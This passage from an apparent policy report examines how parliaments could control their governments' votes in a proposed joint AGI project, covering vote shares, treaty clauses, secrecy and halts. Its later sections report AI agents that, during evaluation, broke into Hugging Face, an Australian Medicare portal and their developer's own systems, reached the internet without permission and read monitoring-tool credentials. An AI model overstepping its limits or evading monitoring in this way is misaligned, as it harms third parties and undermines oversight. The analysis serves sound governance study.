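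When a parliament rarely opposes ministers' positions, the usual explanation is that ministers anticipate objections. A parliament that approved everything would leave the same record, so judging its influence requires looking at what happened before the vote. Mickler considers several reasons why Danish ministers kept their majorities. They may have changed their positions during the meeting or settled them with other parties beforehand, and either would suggest that parliament had influence. But the parties that kept the government in office may have supported its positions anyway.

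There is some direct evidence that governments anticipate parliamentary control. The German government dropped a few small missions to avoid the effort of a parliamentary vote. The Council studies also suggest that strong parliaments affect how governments vote, which would mean that formal powers matter.

Winzen reviewed 29 studies of the effects of parliamentary oversight that had appeared by November 2020. Fourteen reported an effect, eight reported a qualified effect and seven reported none. Many of the studies examined debates or other activity inside parliaments, and journals may be more likely to publish positive results. So there is considerably better evidence that parliaments influence what governments say and how they vote than that they change what international bodies decide.

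### If every parliament binds its government

Another objection is that a form of control that works for one country would cause deadlock if every country adopted it. Suppose a body has nine members, and each may vote yes only if its parliament approves. If each parliament independently has a 90 percent chance of approving a proposal, the chance that it passes under unanimity is 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent. For the proposal to have a 90 percent chance of passing, each parliament would need an almost 99 percent chance of approving it.

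If six votes are enough, one adds the chances that exactly six, seven, eight or nine parliaments approve:

4.5 + 17.2 + 38.7 + 38.7 = 99.2 percent (the parts differ slightly because of rounding).

Majority voting thus removes nearly all the risk of deadlock, but in about 60 percent of cases the proposal passes even though at least one parliament has refused.

Parliaments do not decide independently. They read the same text, react to the same news and often contain allied parties. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a scandal that makes all nine refuse, and that otherwise each approves independently with a probability of 94.7 percent. Each parliament still has a 90 percent chance of approving, but a proposal that needs unanimity now passes 58 percent of the time. Under the six-vote rule, it passes 95 percent of the time, slightly less than before. If all nine always decided alike, it would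 pass 90 percent of the time under either rule.

Parliaments' interests can also conflict, so a change that wins over one parliament can lose the support of another. In the worst case, no two parliaments ever refuse the same proposal. If each of the nine has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that one of them refuses is then 90 percent, and only one proposal in ten gets unanimous support.

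The 90 percent is not fixed either, because negotiators can change a proposal that they expect a parliament to reject. According to Hug and Koenig, governments dropped about half of the issues in the draft Amsterdam Treaty to reach a consensus. The euro countries agreed on the Greek loan in 2015 even though several parliaments had a say. Governments can therefore still agree when all of them are bound, but their agreements can be narrower and, as the IMF's members found, take much longer to reach.

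## How the votes would fall in a joint AGI project

Governments signed several texts on advanced AI in 2026, but by late November none had set up a joint AGI project, so any forecast of how its votes would fall has to rely on published designs. One of the most detailed, by the philosopher William MacAskill, would give the United States just over half the votes. Congress would then be the only parliament that could stop most decisions. Other parliaments would depend largely on a safeguard that appears in his summary but not in his draft treaty.

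### The declarations of 2026

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory tests of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI reached agreed levels of capability. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

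Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a second text in Paris on 9 November, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to sharing information about serious incidents. They did not set up a body that could vote, but they saw value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" improve the reporting of incidents.

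Later in November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia, signed the San Francisco Declaration. It concerns the security of AI supply chains, including threats such as the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. At the same time, VOA reported that the United States and China had still not begun operating the channel they had discussed for warning each other of AI incidents.

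Leaders can usually sign such declarations without asking parliament, because the declarations create no legal obligations. They also create no later votes for a parliament to control. The lists of signatories suggest that a joint project is far away. MacAskill's design needs both the United States and Germany, but of the three texts, the United States signed only the San Francisco one and Germany signed only the September one.

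### The organisation in Shanghai

The treaty that 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 goes further, since it creates a body that can take decisions, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Brazil, Russia, Serbia and Cuba were among its first members (Stan 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). By November it had 38 members. The organisation is supposed to help them exchange expertise, coordinate national strategies and run joint research and training projects, which falls far short of building AGI together.

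Law professor Magliveras (2026) explains that the treaty provides for only two organs, a decision-making Council and a Secretariat. The Council elects its chair at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". It has no voting record yet, and in November China's foreign ministry was still talking about getting the organisation running.

The members' legislatures have not all had the same chance to consider the treaty. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its yearly sessions, approved the treaty on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). The foreign ministry said that China was the first country to approve it (Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026)).

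Russia's government accepted the treaty by a decree signed by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported. The decree took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. A government that can join by decree need not give its parliament even the one vote that most parliaments get, on the founding treaty.

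### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published MacAskill's design in January 2026 in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He named the project after Intelsat, which several governments founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. He calls his support for such a project tentative, expects many of the details to be wrong and does not currently plan to take the work further. The draft is still useful here because it gives specific numbers.

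The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of advanced computer chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, the largest maker of these chips, to make China more likely to join later. He concedes that the group is unrepresentative and unfair to most of the world's population, but thinks a larger one may not be feasible.

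The project would pay one or more companies to develop AGI. Members would agree not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations unless the project approved and could check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The project would therefore have a near-monopoly on the most advanced AI, and a government outvoted in it could not simply build its own system.

Members would vote in proportion to their equity, meaning their share in the ownership of the project.

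| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 percent |
| The eight other founders together | 15 percent |
| Countries "in good standing", which accept the limits on training | 10 percent |
| Other members, including companies, which buy shares in stages | 23 percent |

Companies could own shares and collect profits but would have no votes. Non-member countries in good standing would probably have none either, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions only among the benefits for members.

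### Decisions the United States could take alone

Most decisions need a simple majority. The United States holds 52 percent of the votes, so its representative's vote determines whether these decisions pass, however the other members vote.

A mandate from the Bundestag or the Dutch parliament would therefore not directly affect ordinary decisions. It could still matter indirectly, as votes on World Bank loans do, if the United States wanted to keep its partners content. Intelsat's members settled most questions unanimously, although the United States had a majority there too. But the other governments would depend on American goodwill for any such influence.

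MacAskill defends the American majority on practical grounds. The United States leads in AI and could build AGI alone or leave it to its companies, so it would hardly join a project in which others could outvote it on everything. He also expects faster decisions. His answer to the obvious worry about American dominance is a list of "major decisions" that need two-thirds. The draft treaty names these:

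- which company develops the AI
- the limits on its "model spec", the document that sets out how it should behave
- when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- whether to hand intellectual property to private companies
- whether to exclude a country that wants to join, and which countries are in good standing
- amendments to the treaty, and its enforcement

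The list covers much of what a parliament would care about. For example, MacAskill wants the limits on the model spec to include one that prevents the AI from being loyal to a single country or person. But the list does not mention the project's budget, its power to change the 10²⁷ threshold as AI develops, or permission for a member to train a model above that threshold. If these count as ordinary decisions, the United States could let its own companies train larger models and refuse permission to companies from other countries.

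The draft also has no rule for deciding whether a question is major. If members settled that by simple majority, the United States would choose which decisions needed its partners' support. Germany's Constitutional Court objected to a similar arrangement, finding that the Bundestag's nine-member rescue-fund committee largely decided for itself when a matter was its responsibility.

### Two-thirds of which votes?

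For major decisions, almost everything depends on which shares make up the total, and the draft does not settle this.

| Shares that count toward the total | Total | Two-thirds of it | What the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founders' shares only | 67 | 44.7 | Nothing |
| The founders' shares and the 23 points for sale, if governments buy them all | 90 | 60 | 8 points |
| All shares, with or without votes | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 points |

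On the first count, the United States has 52 of 67 points, or 78 percent, and can make major decisions alone, including amending the treaty. The German court allowed governments to develop NATO's role without a new law, but only within the programme the Bundestag had approved. A treaty that one foreign government could rewrite would be much harder to defend before the same court.

On the last count, the result depends on who else can vote. If no other country has bought shares yet, the United States needs 14.7 of the 15 points that the eight smaller founders hold between them. If they split the 15 equally, each has 1.875, so one refusal would leave the proposal with 65.1 percent and defeat it, giving every founder's parliament a veto.

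An equal split is unlikely, though, because founders would invest in proportion to their equity, and New Zealand's economy is about a twentieth the size of Germany's. If the eight divided the 15 points by the size of their economies, New Zealand would get roughly 0.2. The proposal would pass without New Zealand's vote, because the other founders have a third of a point to spare. New Zealand might not even have a seat on the governing board, because MacAskill reserves seats for countries with more than 1 percent of the investment.

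The veto would also disappear once other governments bought voting shares. If they held all 23 points, the United States could seek the 14.7 it needs from them instead of from the founders.

Who buys the shares also matters. If only voting shares count, the United States' 52 points give it two-thirds by itself as long as the total is no more than 78. The founders hold 67, so other governments would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 points before the United States needed anyone's support. That would never happen if companies bought most of the shares. The sale of shares is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States, which has the most to lose from sales to governments, might also control how fast those sales went ahead.

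### Four refusals

MacAskill's summary includes a second test that would make most of these problems less serious. A major decision would also need the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founding members, each counted once, so New Zealand would count for as much as Japan. With nine founding members, at least six would have to agree, and any four could block a decision regardless of their voting weight.

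The draft treaty, in the appendix to the same document, requires only two-thirds of the vote share. MacAskill presumably meant to include both tests, since he says that major decisions should place meaningful limits on American power. But parliaments would be asked to approve the treaty, and unless it included the second test, eight of them would have no dependable influence.

Under the founders' test, a decision needs six governments to agree, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. A rule against voting yes without parliament's approval would therefore be enough, whereas Germany had to forbid its representatives to abstain on some EU and rescue-fund votes.

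Under the test, a small founder's vote would decide the result fairly often. Suppose the United States supports a proposal, and seven of the other founders are each as likely to vote yes as no. The remaining founder decides the result if exactly four of the seven vote yes. That happens in 35 of the 128 possible combinations, or 27 percent of the time, which is more often than most small countries' votes are decisive in the EU's Council.

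Deadlock would be unlikely unless the United States refused. If nine parliaments each had an independent 90 percent chance of approving a proposal, at least six would almost always approve it. But the American vote has to be one of the six, since no proposal can reach two-thirds of the equity without it. That requirement lowers the chance of approval to 89.5 percent, and nearly all the failures would come from an American refusal.

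Four governments could also agree to vote together. MacAskill suggests that a group of democracies form a coalition before approaching the United States, to improve their bargaining position. The European countries did this in the Intelsat negotiations. A coalition of four would have a dependable veto over major decisions, but each parliament would have to control both what its minister agreed with the partners and how the minister voted afterwards. The Bundestag has the same difficulty when finance ministers reach a deal in the Eurogroup before they vote in the rescue fund.

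The founders could also use some of their power without voting. MacAskill wants to encrypt the model weights, if technically possible, and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use the weights unless six founders agreed. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and all would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. These measures would protect the smaller founders if the United States ignored the votes and took over the project. The kill switches would also let a prime minister shut down a data centre without a vote in the project or in parliament, so a law that regulated only the country's votes would not cover one of its most important decisions.

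### What the founders' parliaments could do today

None of the nine founders has a general rule requiring its government to ask parliament before voting in a body like this. They differ more in how they join treaties.

| Founder | What parliament must do before the country joins | Existing rules on later votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Depends on how the president joins | None in general; Congress writes them for particular bodies |
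| Germany | Pass a law | For some EU decisions, euro rescue loans and sending soldiers abroad |
| Netherlands | Approve, by a vote or by silence | For a few EU decisions |
| Japan | Approve | None in general |
| South Korea | Approve treaties on important international organisations | None in general |
| Britain | Nothing, but the House of Commons can block ratification | None in general |
| Canada | Nothing; the government shows it the treaty first | None in general |
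| Australia | Nothing; a committee examines the treaty | None in general |
| New Zealand | Nothing; a committee examines the treaty | None in general |

Germany comes closest to having a usable rule. The euro cases established that the Bundestag must approve each large aid measure that commits German money abroad, and somebody could sue to extend that principle to a very expensive AI project. The argument might fail, because buying a share in a business differs from guaranteeing another country's debts. The Bundestag would protect its control more reliably by passing an act that lists the votes needing its approval, as the act on the euro rescue fund does. The court's doctrine of responsibility for integration would not obviously apply, since the project would have little connection with the EU.

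The Dutch parliament has used a milder form of prior approval. When it approved the EU's treaties, it required ministers to get its consent before they supported certain decisions on justice and home affairs. If neither chamber asks for an explicit vote within 15 days of receiving the draft, the law treats parliament as having consented. If neither country's parliament acted within that time, a Dutch minister under a rule like this could vote yes, while a German minister under the rescue-fund rule would still have to vote no.

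Britain used to have stricter rules. The European Union Act 2011 barred ministers from voting for a long list of EU decisions unless parliament had approved them by an act, and some also needed a referendum. Parliament repealed it in 2018, as part of leaving the EU. For other treaties, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the House of Commons delay ratification by 21 sitting days each time it objects. That act does not cover decisions made under a treaty, unless they amend the treaty. British ministers could therefore vote on when to deploy an AGI without telling parliament beforehand.

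Parliament can examine treaties only as a matter of government policy in Canada and Australia, and under its own rules of procedure in New Zealand. The Japanese and South Korean constitutions give parliament a real vote on joining. South Korea's covers treaties on important international organisations and treaties that impose heavy financial burdens, and the treaty for a joint AGI project would almost certainly be both. Neither constitution regulates how the government votes once the country is a member.

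All these parliaments would nevertheless have a good opportunity to write such rules. A government that promised to stop large training runs outside the project would need a law to make its own companies comply. In Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, where a treaty does not change domestic law by itself, parliament would have to pass that law. Members could add a section on the government's votes in the project. They would have to insist on it even though the government usually has a majority, and they would probably be under pressure to let the project begin.

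The American president might resist such a section for other reasons, since presidents claim control over diplomacy. South Korea's elected president also concludes treaties, and lawyers there might raise similar objections. In the other seven countries the government depends on parliament's confidence, so ministers could hardly claim that parliament had no right to instruct them.

Parliaments could also use their control of spending to influence the project. MacAskill estimates that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, and he wants the project to fund larger runs than companies would otherwise attempt. If the founders had to pay for a trillion-dollar run in proportion to their equity, the United States would owe 520 billion dollars and the other eight 150 billion between them. No government could spend that much without its parliament's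 approval. But a threat to withhold 19 billion dollars, the average for the eight smaller founders, would have little effect if other investors were waiting to buy the shares. Congress could stop the project by refusing to pay, unless the president raised the money elsewhere, for which Intelsat offers a precedent.

### The company that cast the American vote

In August 1962 Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act, which set up a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to create a global satellite system with other countries. President Kennedy's advisers had disagreed about ownership. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with foreign governments, and the Defense Department preferred a private owner because it feared that legislation would take too long. Congress settled on a private company with some public influence.

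Telephone companies and other carriers owned half of Comsat, and the general public owned the other half. Each group had six directors on the board, and the president appointed another three, with the Senate's consent. When the United States signed the agreements that created Intelsat in 1964, it named Comsat as its representative on the governing committee, so a company that answered mainly to shareholders cast the American votes.

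The United States had a decisive share of the votes on Intelsat's governing committee. It started with about 60 percent, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), and the agreements guaranteed it more than half. Each member's share depended on its use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. They included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the American share. Comsat, which cast the American votes, also managed the satellite system for the committee, so it had the most votes in the body that was supposed to supervise it.

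Fourteen kinds of important decisions needed 12.5 points on top of the American share. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so at least some European governments had to agree. But for some of these decisions, including those on the budget, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. Comsat could then win with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan alone. If a European parliament had taken three months to approve a contract, its country's vote would no longer have been needed. Anyone drafting a rule of prior approval needs to take such clauses into account.

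The 1962 act required the president to supervise Comsat's dealings with foreign governments, and officials instructed Comsat how to vote. Congress had no part in those instructions. It could hold hearings or rewrite the act, but it could not withhold money, as it usually could, because Comsat had raised $200 million by selling shares and Intelsat, unlike the World Bank, did not depend on Congress for funding.

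Congress eventually found another way to put pressure on Intelsat. In 2000 it passed the ORBIT Act, which tied Intelsat's access to the American market to its becoming a private company on terms that helped competition. Intelsat privatised the next year, partly because competition from fibre-optic cables and other satellites was already pushing it in that direction. Congress's power came from the size of the American market, so a smaller founder's parliament could not apply the same pressure.

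MacAskill's draft avoids part of the problem by giving companies no votes and putting representatives of countries on the board, but it does not say who may represent a country. A government could appoint an executive from the company that develops the AI, or create a new company to hold its shares. The vote would then pass to someone whom parliament could not directly instruct or dismiss.

The original Intelsat also suggests that the first distribution of votes need not last. Its 1964 agreements were temporary. Under the permanent ones, which took effect in 1973, the American share could not exceed 40 percent and Comsat lost management of the system. MacAskill copies the temporary first agreement and would replace his treaty within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Parliaments would then vote again. But while a satellite network could change hands without much harm to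 anyone, a government that had controlled AGI for five years might see little reason to give up its majority. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its lead is growing.

### Bostrom's alternative: shares instead of votes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different design in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more private companies would develop AGI and be open to investors from around the world. The government of the country where a company is based, most likely the United States, would set safety and security rules and strengthen how the company is run. Foreign governments could buy shares, but they would not sit on a council that voted on each important decision.

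A foreign government with 5 percent of such a company's ordinary shares would have 5 percent of the votes at a shareholders' meeting. Shareholders elect directors and approve some large transactions, but they do not normally decide when the company releases a product. Many technology companies also have special shares that let their founders outvote everyone else. Even a parliament that completely controlled its government's shares would therefore have little say over the deployment of a model.

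Parliaments have some experience overseeing shareholder votes. Norway's government owns small stakes in thousands of companies through its oil fund. Parliament sets the legal framework, the finance ministry issues guidelines and the central bank votes the shares. Members of parliament can change the bank's voting principles, but they do not instruct it before each meeting. This resembles Congress's standing instructions at the World Bank, though the fund's vote is even less likely to change the result.

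The host country's legislature would be in a much stronger position. Congress could set conditions for training and deployment by ordinary law, and courts could enforce them against the company. Presidents could not object that Congress was interfering in foreign relations, as they do when it instructs diplomats. The American vote in MacAskill's project is also powerful, but Congress would have to control it through a president who might disagree.

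Bostrom's design has advantages that may outweigh this imbalance. The companies already exist, so nobody has to negotiate voting shares before work starts, and people in countries that MacAskill leaves out could own part of the result. For the parliaments of the other eight founders, the choice depends heavily on the sentence missing from MacAskill's treaty. With the founders' test, any four of their governments could block the deployment of a model, but without it, their votes might give them little more power than shares would. Under Bostrom's design, they could restrict what the company sold in their countries, as the EU does with its AI Act, but they could not stop it from training a model in the United States.

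## Secrecy, speed and irreversible decisions in a joint AGI project

A parliament that wanted to control its government's votes in a project like MacAskill's would need different tools for different decisions. Some decisions could wait a year for a law, but governments might have only hours to shut down a dangerous model. Some decisions would have to stay secret for a time. Nobody could reverse the release of a model's weights, because anyone who had copied them could keep them.

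### Which tool for which decision

The table matches six decisions to tools that parliaments already use. The matches are inferred from how the tools worked elsewhere, since there is no AGI project in which to test them.

| Decision | Urgency | Need for secrecy | Can members undo it? | Tool that seems to fit | If parliament does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty amendment | Low | None | Only by a further amendment | Approval by law | Vote no |
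| Limits on the model spec | Low | Little | Yes, for later models | Committee mandate | Talks continue, but no yes vote |
| Start of a large training run | Low | Technical details | They can stop it but not recover the money | Standing conditions tied to funding | No money, no yes vote |
| Deployment | Sometimes high | Some test results | Partly | Approval by resolution, with a short deadline | Vote no |
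| Release of weights | Low | Little | No | Approval by resolution, without exceptions | Vote no |
| Emergency halt | Hours | Often, at first | Yes | Government acts, parliament votes later | Halt lasts for a fixed period |

A parliamentary mandate suits the model spec because governments would negotiate its wording, and a parliament that voted only at the end could not change it. The mandate should include a few requirements that members of parliament can check, for example that the spec rules out the model being loyal to any one country.

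Governments would know about a large training run months ahead, since they would have to pay for chips and electricity. MacAskill does not list the start of a run as a major decision, but his draft treaty, published by Forethought, requires the project to follow a "responsible scaling policy", which members would adopt by two-thirds of the vote share. Such policies usually set out the safety measures a developer needs before it builds or uses a more capable model. A parliament could refuse money for any run that did not meet the policy, and could require the safety plan to be available for 120 days first, as Congress did with environmental assessments at the World Bank.

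Parliaments would be unwise to reserve all their control for decisions about deployment. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from the American company OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into an Australian government website. OpenAI was still evaluating the models, and the main one in the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that the company never meant to release.

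Parliament should still vote on deployment, because the project's members can withdraw a model later but cannot undo the harm it has done, and by then hospitals or companies may depend on it. Routine updates could go ahead after a notice to parliament. Deciding which updates are routine is difficult, because a government could help design an update to stay just below any threshold, as the Treasury could with an issue of new IMF reserves.

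### What a parliament could have done in July 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), though other accounts start the attack on 11 July. The agents were looking for answers to a test of their hacking skills. At one stage they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator rights over several of Hugging Face's computing clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison).

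No parliament could have met, learned the facts and voted in 13 hours. The Bundestag needed eight days to approve the final terms of the Greek loan, which was fast for a parliament.

OpenAI had received warnings much earlier, however. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.

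The alert came at least 12 days before the attack, which is longer than the Bundestag took to decide on Greece. But OpenAI did not publish its account of the warnings until 26 August, and no outsider could have acted on an alert they did not know about.

A parliament can address part of this problem by deciding in advance what should trigger a halt. It could instruct its representative to demand a halt whenever AI agents reach a network their test was supposed to keep them out of, unless a named committee agrees otherwise. Under that instruction, the staff on duty would not have made the final decision, provided someone had told the representative about the breach.

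There would be false alarms, and each could set the project back by days. Agents might also interfere with the alarm. OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

### Halt first, but vote before a release

A government can halt a model first and ask parliament afterwards because most effects of a halt can be reversed. After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated its prototype, encrypted it and barred researchers from using it, and it could presumably undo all three steps. Germany's emergency rule also lets the government deploy troops before the Bundestag votes, but a short rescue mission may be over by then. After a halt, parliament could still decide whether the model should run again.

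A halt may interrupt services that people rely on while rivals keep working. MacAskill does not explain who could turn the data centres back on after one founder's leader used the kill switches. If a halt ended unless parliament voted to extend it, members could restart a dangerous model by doing nothing, but if it continued until parliament voted to end it, one prime minister could stop the project for months. As a compromise, a halt could last 30 days, after which the founders would have to vote on whether to restart.

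Parliament has to approve a release of model weights beforehand, because a later vote of disapproval could not recover the copies. Supporters of open models could object that defenders sometimes need them quickly. For example, Hugging Face first tried to fight an attack with models from the American company Anthropic, but they refused much of the work because of their safeguards. Its staff then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

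That is a good argument for having open models, but a weak one for releasing an AGI's weights without a vote. Z.ai's model was already available when the attack began, and an AGI project could give trusted defenders access to a model without publishing its weights.

### What members need to know, and who tells them

To judge a deployment, members would need to know what the model can do, which tests it failed, how confident the testers are and what went wrong during training. They would rarely need the weights or the code, which a thief would want most. But a test report can also be dangerous, for example if it describes how the model broke into a power company's computers.

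MacAskill notes that involving more people could make the project harder to secure, and the founders' parliaments have more than 3,000 members in total. The four founders outside the existing intelligence partnership would need similar arrangements, but an agreement between governments does not automatically let members of parliament see the material.

Parliaments usually handle secret decisions through a small committee with security clearance. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted such a committee for secret bond purchases but rejected it for most other rescue-fund decisions. A committee overseeing an AGI project could easily come to depend on the government it was supposed to check, because ministers would choose what to show it and supply the experts who explained the material. In Britain, the prime minister nominates the members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee and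 can require it to leave material out of its reports.

In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a secret briefing on an American surveillance programme. He wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not fully evaluate the programme because he could not consult his staff. He kept a sealed copy of the letter and released it in December 2005, after the press had revealed the programme. The administration was then defending itself by pointing out that it had briefed leaders in Congress.

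A committee would depend less on the government if it had its own security-cleared engineers and lawyers, and if opposition members could call witnesses. It should also be able to refer a decision to the full chamber without revealing secret information. For example, members might vote on whether to support a deployment knowing only that the committee was divided over the safety tests. They would have less information than they wanted, but ministers would have to defend the decision in public.

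### Australia found out 83 days late

A parliament's right to information from ministers does not help if the ministers have not been informed themselves. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent told to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

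Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email a day and a half later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and rated its impact low. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until 19 September.

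Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the hack public in New York four days later and criticised OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Australian parliament received almost 100 pages of the correspondence on 23 November, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for it.

The prime minister's office thus heard of the breach after 92 days, 83 of them before OpenAI sent its email. A law requiring ministers to inform parliament immediately could not have shortened those 83 days. Without the email, the government might never have known, as Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

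Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, but had learned that it was better to share even partial information. The government also wanted to control the timing of disclosure. On 18 September the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

In a joint project, the company that built the AI would learn of most incidents first. The treaty could require it to report them within a fixed time, directly to the parliament and government of every founding state. The EU already sends the agendas and minutes of Council meetings to national parliaments and governments at the same time. Incident reports would often need to go to a committee whose members have security clearance, but ministers would no longer decide when those members found out.

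### Treaty clauses that would make room for parliaments

A parliament's rules for its minister work better if the other governments have agreed to wait for that parliament. A treaty for a joint AGI project could include five clauses for this purpose.

The first is a notice period. Article 48(7) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* gives any national parliament six months to block the use of the general bridging clause. Six months would suit amendments to an AGI treaty but is far too long for deployments. For ordinary draft laws, the EU gives parliaments eight weeks, with an exception for urgent cases. That would be a reasonable starting point for the model spec and the release of weights.

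The treaty could also recognise scrutiny reservations. While Britain was in the EU, its ministers were not supposed to agree in the Council to a proposal that a parliamentary committee was still examining, as the House of Lords European Union Committee explained in 2009. The rule did not require other governments to wait, so they could still outvote Britain. An AGI treaty could give each parliament the right to postpone each major decision once, by 21 days.

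A third clause would state what happens if a parliament does not respond. Article 48 of the EU treaty contains two opposite defaults. A change under paragraph 7 can go ahead if no national parliament objects, but under paragraph 6 a change to the treaty's rules on internal policies cannot take effect until every member state has approved it under its own constitution. Paragraph 6 is the better model for decisions to release weights.

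The default also needs a narrow definition of urgency. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed new rules for Europol, the EU's police agency. Campaigners who oppose the rules wrote in EDRi's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* (2026) that Europol could start sensitive data processing without its data protection watchdog's approval if Europol considered the matter urgent or the watchdog gave no opinion within two months. If an AGI project could also decide for itself what was urgent, it could avoid most parliamentary deadlines.

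Under the fourth clause, a yes vote on a listed decision would count only if the government also submitted proof of its parliament's approval, such as a certificate from the speaker. EU treaty changes have a similar requirement, since each country must ratify them under its own constitutional rules. But some founders' constitutions require no parliamentary vote, so the AGI treaty would have to require one. The other governments would see at once if the certificate was missing, so they could not accept a vote like Gewessler's and leave the dispute to national law.

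The last clause would make decisions expire unless members renewed them. A permission to deploy a model could lapse after a year, as most German troop mandates do. In 2014 the EU adopted economic sanctions against Russia that all member states had to renew, usually every six months. This gave single governments, especially Hungary's, regular opportunities to demand concessions. In December 2025 the other governments used a qualified majority vote to keep the Russian central bank's assets frozen indefinitely, so that freeze no longer needed unanimous renewal. An expiry clause therefore needs safeguards to stop members from bypassing it when they find it inconvenient.

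### Would delay help rivals?

MacAskill himself lists falling behind competitors as a risk of an international project. China would probably start outside the project, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson has said that Beijing opposes closed groupings in AI (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). If a Chinese developer were a month behind, the project could lose its lead during an eight-week notice period.

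But MacAskill also wants the project to go slowly at crucial points. He proposes training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that the project gets far enough ahead to pause, and he thinks pausing for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. A project with such a lead could wait eight weeks for parliaments, especially since safety tests could continue in the meantime.

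The objection is much stronger if the project's lead over rivals is small. Governments would then be under the most pressure to skip a vote, but also to deploy a model before testing it properly. Parliaments could agree in advance to a shorter deadline for decisions on deployment, but keep the full period for decisions on releasing model weights, because a release would give rivals the technology anyway.

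### Could one parliament hold up everyone else?

In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region of about 3.6 million people, held up the EU's trade agreement with Canada because Belgium could not sign without the region's consent. Wallonia gave way after Belgium promised, among other things, to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the agreement's investment tribunals were lawful, and the court later found that they were.

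In MacAskill's design, only Congress could block a major decision alone, because of the American share of the votes. Under the founders' test, any other parliament would need the support of three others. Drafters who adopted the notice period from Article 48(7) would therefore have to decide whether to adopt its veto too. They could limit the veto to treaty amendments and give parliaments only the notice period for other decisions.

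### A government that no longer needs its parliament

Votes of no confidence, court rulings and budget cuts work because officials, soldiers and taxpayers stop cooperating with ministers who defy them. A government whose AI could do much of their work would need less cooperation and might ignore its parliament. The treaty clauses alone would not prevent that.

If the founders split the encrypted model weights among themselves, as MacAskill proposes, a country could give its part to an officer of parliament or a court instead of a minister. This might help because a forged certificate alone would not let the minister take part in unlocking the model.

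This arrangement would work only if the encryption worked, and the theft of credentials in July is a reason to doubt that it would. Parliaments would also have to insist on the arrangement before the project built AGI, while ministers still needed parliamentary votes and money.

### People outside the founding countries

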